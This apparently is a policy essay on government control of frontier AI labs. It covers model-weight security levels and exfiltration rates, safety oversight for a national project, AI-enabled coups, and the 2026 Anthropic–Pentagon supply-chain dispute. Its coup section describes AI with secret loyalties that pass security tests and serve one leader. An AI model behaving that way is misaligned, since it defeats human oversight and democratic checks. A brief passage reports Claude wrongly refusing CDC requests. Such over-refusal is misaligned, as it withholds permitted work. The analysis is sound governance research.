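Most federal specialists earn less than $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered some AI researchers tens of millions of dollars. The government could pay more by hiring a contractor to run the project, as it does at Sandia. But money may not be enough. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals and still had not caught up with the best American labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

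jhallard was responding to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, during which the department designated the company a supply chain risk. The essay imagines what might happen if the government forced a lab to remove a model's refusals:

1. Employees stop working late and spend more time on memos to protect themselves.
2. Three or four senior researchers leave, and their colleagues have to take over systems they do not fully understand.
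3. Investors worry that the government will seize the company's technology, so the lab struggles to pay for the compute it has ordered.
4. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows research further.
5. Customers move to better products, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer a leader.

This is a thought experiment, but AI lab employees have made a similar threat to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, though. If the government took over every American lab, researchers who refused to work for it would have to go abroad, change fields or retire.

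Even a modest slowdown could erase much of a country's lead. If a takeover slowed research by 30% for a year, the country would lose 3.6 months of progress, about half of a seven-month lead over China. If the merged project then worked 20% faster than the separate labs had, it would need another 18 months to make up the loss.

Automation may make it less disruptive for a government to take over an AI lab. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if 15 executives directed mostly automated research, it would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government that wanted control could therefore lose less by waiting for research to be automated, unless a rival was about to overtake it.

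### What it takes to protect model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
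| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

Researchers put AI companies at level two or three in 2025. RAND judged in 2024 that level five was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the 32 experts it interviewed thought level three would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

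Limiting how fast data can leave a network can make stealing an AI model very slow. If a model takes up 5 terabytes and data can leave at only 10 kilobytes a second, copying it would take nearly 16 years. But a lab that sends customers 10 million words a second, at about six bytes a word, needs a connection 6,000 times as fast. A thief who gained full use of that connection could copy the model in about a day.

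Level five is therefore much easier to achieve for a model that developers use only for research. A government project could afford to keep its best model off the market because taxpayers would cover the cost. Companies may eventually be able to afford this too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) designed their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mainly for labs close to automating AI research. They expect these labs to gain more from using their models internally than from selling access.

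The draft prepares for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach level five within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. That requires decisions now, because secure buildings and chips take years to design.

Protecting the weights would not protect a lab's research ideas. A later RAND report finds that these are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Rivals can also learn from a lab's models through distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of doing this.

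### What only a government can supply

The government could require companies to take many of the measures that level five needs, but it would have to provide others itself. The table draws mainly on the draft standard and on proposals in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 RAND report.

| Need | What companies could do if required | What the government would have to supply |
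|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy staff | Interviews, monitoring and a rule that nobody handles weights alone | Intelligence records and legal authority for deeper checks |
| Realistic tests | Attacks by hired security firms | Attacks with intelligence agencies' secret methods |
| Secure hardware | Inspections and approved suppliers | Secret technology against tampering |
| Early warning | Reports of suspicious approaches to staff | Intelligence about planned thefts |

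The government could supply all of this to private labs. Nevo proposes that intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every three months, using previously unknown software flaws and physical break-ins, and make companies fix the weaknesses they find. He also wants secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them and could use them for sensitive models.

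*America's Superintelligence Project* shows why a government project might need new data centres. Existing American data centres rely on important components from China, some of which could contain tools for spying or sabotage, and moving production to the United States would take years. A project that took over these data centres would face the same risk.

Lab insiders also told its two authors that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One former OpenAI researcher, who did not claim direct knowledge, guessed that the company cared more about winning the race than about security because it expected only a mild punishment for failing to protect its models. If he was right, large fines or a threat to close insecure data centres could make the company give security more priority without a change of owner.

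Governments have a mixed record of keeping secrets. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. In 2016, a CIA employee copied up to 34 terabytes of the agency's hacking tools and documents. That much storage could hold six copies of the model in the earlier example. The agency didn't notice until WikiLeaks began publishing the files the next year. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials think US agencies have not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology.

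Private contractors can also keep valuable secrets. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the government did not acknowledge it until 1988. Lockheed worked under military security rules and sold the aircraft only to the US Air Force, which made secrecy much easier than it would be for an AI lab with millions of customers.

### A safety design for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government project to centralise AGI development could catch dangers early, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Technical teams would test models at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power), and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities.

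How often a lab tests its models depends heavily on the size of the increase in effective compute that triggers a test. Under the safety policies the labs had in 2025, OpenAI tested its models each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, OpenAI would have to test about every 3.6 months, Anthropic about every 7.2 months, and Google DeepMind about every 9.3 months.

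Test results would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Either technical staff or leaders could order an emergency pause. Before each new stage of development, the team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would then decide whether the team could proceed.

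Staff could also object through a formal process that kept their names secret and required their complaints to be resolved. That requirement matters because managers can hear a warning and still ignore it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the warning, and seven astronauts died.

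Congress could require almost all of these measures at private labs, including the board's power to refuse permission. The measures are therefore a better argument for strict supervision than for public ownership.

### Does ending domestic rivalry make a project safer?

If all American labs were under one management, they would no longer fear losing to one another, which is the main reason for haste in Gan's model. A public project would also have no investors to satisfy and would not need to release an AI model to cover its costs.

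But a government can also put pressure on a project that has no domestic competitor. Apollo's managers rushed to meet President Kennedy's deadline and beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. NASA stopped crewed flights for about 20 months, redesigned the spacecraft and still met the deadline. A national AI project with a lead over its rivals could also pause to fix problems, but only if its first serious accident was small enough to recover from.

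State monopolies can also hide their mistakes. In 1975, an accident near Leningrad revealed a dangerous flaw in a Soviet reactor design. Officials kept the details from people who operated similar reactors, one of which exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

The US Navy has a much better record. It has run nuclear-powered vessels since 1955 without a reactor accident that harmed the public, although much of the work is secret. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for about three decades, personally interviewed officers who wanted to join and could reject contractors' work. His successors serve eight-year terms, which partly protects them from political pressure. The navy's example supports Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a powerful board of experts, but the navy's engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI.

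Secrecy would also cut the project off from the outsiders who now find faults in AI. Independent researchers and companies that had been hacked helped expose the accidents of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found, which would be impossible if one organisation owned both.

If a project's own staff have a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, and three outside groups each have an independent 30% chance, the chance that everyone misses it is about 14%, compared with 40% for the staff alone. To match that without outsiders, the project's internal auditors and risk team would each need about a 41% chance of catching a flaw the staff had missed. They would also have to work independently, which is difficult if both depend on the same leaders for money and information.

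Experts with security clearances could replace some of the lost criticism. During the Cold War, a group of independent scientists called JASON reviewed secret American defence work. A similar group could examine an AI project's tests, but it would learn only what the project's managers and staff were willing to show it.

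## Who would control AI that the state controls?

If outside experts see only what a secret project's managers choose to show them, the public has to trust the managers and the officials above them. The public would have to trust them a great deal, because advanced AI could let a government act without the soldiers, civil servants and technical staff whose cooperation it now needs. If companies keep the technology, the public has to trust their executives instead.

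### Two fears

In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk declined. He may have been right to fear a wider war, but one businessman had decided how an army could fight. The head of a lab with superintelligence could have this kind of power over much more than internet coverage. Voters could not remove such a person, and officials with weaker AI might not notice if that person abused the power.

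People who fear the state more than they fear companies point out that it already has police, prisons and an army. A government can fine a company, break it up or arrest its managers, but no higher authority can do the same to a government. The main restraints on a government are its own institutions and its dependence on people who might refuse to help.

### How AI could make consent unnecessary

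Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They see leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

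*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In March 2004, senior US Justice Department officials prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme, and President George W. Bush agreed to change it. Technical staff can also expose what they are asked to do. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls.

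AI could remove these checks gradually, and each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency:

1. Agencies use AI for analysis and advice, while their staff still make the decisions.
2. AI does more of the work, and agencies stop replacing people who leave. Fewer people know enough to object.
3. AI operates weapons, databases and networks directly, so an order no longer passes through a soldier or official who could refuse it.
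4. AI also maintains and improves these systems. If the remaining experts resign, everything keeps running.
5. Whoever controls the AI's instructions can ignore a court or legislature, because nobody whose help they need will take its side.

Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if ten military units all obey it, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If ten copies of one AI model replace the units, they will probably all make the same choice, so a 20% chance of refusal leaves the order an 80% chance of success. If someone has trained the model to obey one leader, that leader's order has close to a 100% chance of success.

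That training might be hard to detect. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests but serve the person who had them built. They also warn of exclusive access, where a few officials or executives could use AI's superhuman planning and persuasion to gain power before anyone else has similar tools. In an interview (Wiblin 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*), Davidson also describes private groups that build their own armed forces and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. The danger therefore exists under both state and private ownership.

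A coup of this kind would need far more capable and trusted military AI than any country has today, but mass surveillance needs much less. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million, nearly as many as the whole federal civilian workforce. AI that can read messages and compare records could do much of their work.

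### One project or several

A national project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) weigh this against the possible benefits, including pooled resources, fewer targets for spies and less racing between Western labs. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, but they call the question very unclear and would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for a single project.

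Several labs can check one another because each has AI that could help detect or resist another's bid for power. But more labs also means more people who might try. If the leaders of each of five labs had a 1% chance of attempting to seize power, and an attempt had a 10% chance of success when the other four labs helped to resist it, the overall risk would be about 0.5%. A single project whose leaders were equally likely to try would be safer only if their attempt had less than a 50% chance of success. The advantage of having several labs disappears if one gets so far ahead that the others cannot resist it.

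Aschenbrenner replies that constitutional institutions have passed many more tests than company boards. His claim has some support, since President Truman gave back the steel mills as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him, whereas OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out for more than a few days. But Truman needed people to carry out his orders, and a president with advanced AI might not. Private labs are also subject to courts and legislatures, so boards would not be the only check on AI in private hands.

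Those institutions are better judged by whether they protect a company that refuses a government demand. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War tested this.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude could analyse foreign intelligence and assist with offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputes.

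The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once it was running on the department's systems. If officials broke the agreement, the company would probably have learned of it only through a leak.

In autumn 2025, the US defense department wanted Claude for its GenAI.mil platform and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and AI could combine such records into a profile of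 almost every citizen.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he would not let a supplier veto the department's decisions. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

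The threats were hard to reconcile, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case. Using the act would have meant that Claude was essential to national security, and the designation meant that it was a danger. Hegseth chose the designation. The act might not have worked anyway. jhallard explains that a model can learn in training to refuse certain requests, so the lab might have to train a version without those refusals as well as delete a clause from the contract. That version would arguably be a new product.

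Anthropic rejected the demand on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave some six months to make the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers raised concerns with the company, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

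The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Michael now helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force.

His memo raised some reasonable concerns. The department depended on a model that it could not fully understand and that Anthropic would keep replacing with new versions. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander under attack could not wait for the company to respond.

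Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in it.

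### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

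The courts then reached opposite results.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the department acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
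| Failure to give notice first | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had complained in a memo about the company's hostility "through the press", and Hegseth had publicly attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating with Anthropic and later worked with it on Mythos. Her order allowed the department to choose another supplier but barred it from imposing a wider punishment.

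The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Even without a kill switch, the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department needs new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

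Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive acts such as sabotage, and it did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

One designation could fall while the other survived because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive, which matters more for political liberty. If officials can describe punishment for criticism as a response to a contract dispute, other contractors will be careful about what they say.

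On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

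### What Memorandum 11 changed

On 5 June 2026, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, Trump signed a new policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden memorandum and made several changes that bear on the dispute:

- Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
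- As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Exceptions can last up to a year.
- They must speed up their adoption of advanced models from several suppliers.
- They may not use AI for censorship or for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.
- Hegseth had 90 days to update the department's rules on autonomous weapons.

The memorandum turned a dispute with one company into a general policy, but it does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". Anthropic could argue that it already complied, since it had no means of shutting down Claude on military systems. Officials could answer that training a model to refuse certain orders also prevents its use. A company would have to guess which interpretation officials would adopt.

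The ban on surveillance is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it covers only surveillance that is unauthorised or already illegal. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are more favourable to the memo in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, the former NSA official, sees it as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it cannot build itself. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the memo and welcomes its emphasis on human commanders' responsibility, but he doubts that people will trust the Trump administration to apply it.

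### Who should decide what is allowed?

The government argues that elected officials, within the law, should decide how the armed forces fight. A supplier's executives do not answer to voters and may know little about the operation they object to. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. Another company might use the same freedom to hinder a president it disliked.

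Anthropic argues that a developer knows how its model fails and should not have to sell the model for uses the developer considers unsafe. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that if Claude does not meet the government's needs, the government can decline to buy it.

The word "lawful" also gives citizens less protection than it seems to. The NSA collected Americans' phone records for years with the approval of a secret court. In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, officials could have had AI analyse those records the whole time, believing that they were obeying the law.

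The government therefore has a good argument against a private veto and a much weaker one for punishing a supplier that openly declines. Neither argument shows what the limits should be. Nguyen thinks Congress should set them, which would give them democratic authority and make them harder for a company or a president to change.

### Safeguards

A state that controlled AI could accept limits on its own power. The dispute suggests how much each of the main proposals would achieve.

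| Safeguard | What it would have changed | What it would not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Little, since the department already had alternatives | Pressure on Anthropic to accept the demand |
| Legislative oversight | Congress could have set the limits in law and barred the designation | Secret violations that nobody reported to Congress |
| Judicial review | It overturned one designation and the ban on contractors' unrelated business | The designation under the 2018 law, so far |
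| Published rules for model behaviour | Officials could have checked new versions for hidden restrictions | The disagreement about what the rules should allow |
| Protected refusal | Anthropic could have declined without being designated | The department's freedom to buy elsewhere |

Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This makes it harder for one company to coerce the government or build a secret loyalty into every system. But it protects citizens only if an abuse would need more than one supplier's help. Suppose three suppliers' models each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an illegal order. An order that needs all three models has about a 51% chance of going ahead, compared with over 99% if any one of them is enough.

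Congress could act on both parts of the dispute. In July 2026, a defence bill included a provision to stop officials from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would need separate provisions. Legislators would also need regular access to secret programmes and permission to warn the public, since some senators knew about the collection of phone records but could not describe it openly.

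Courts protected Anthropic, but Lin's final ruling came six months after the ultimatum expired. A small company might have given in or gone bankrupt by then. Citizens are in a worse position than a contractor because someone under secret surveillance may never learn of it and so never sue. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

Published rules would address the D.C. Circuit's concern about new versions. A company would list the requests its model should refuse, and independent evaluators would test each version against the list. The department already tested Claude before using it, so the rules would mainly show testers what to look for. Testers could still miss a secret loyalty designed to stay hidden during tests. If the government ran the labs, the evaluators would have to be independent of the officials giving the orders.

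A right to refuse could protect employees as well as companies. A government project could let staff report illegal orders to Congress without losing their jobs or clearances. This protection would help only while people still did enough of the work to notice such orders.

If AI replaced most of the people who carry out a government's orders, the models might have to refuse some orders themselves. American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and Congress could require military AI to do the same. The refusals would sometimes be wrong. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Officials who controlled the training could also remove the refusals from the next version, so any such law would need inspectors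 outside the chain of command with the power to block it.
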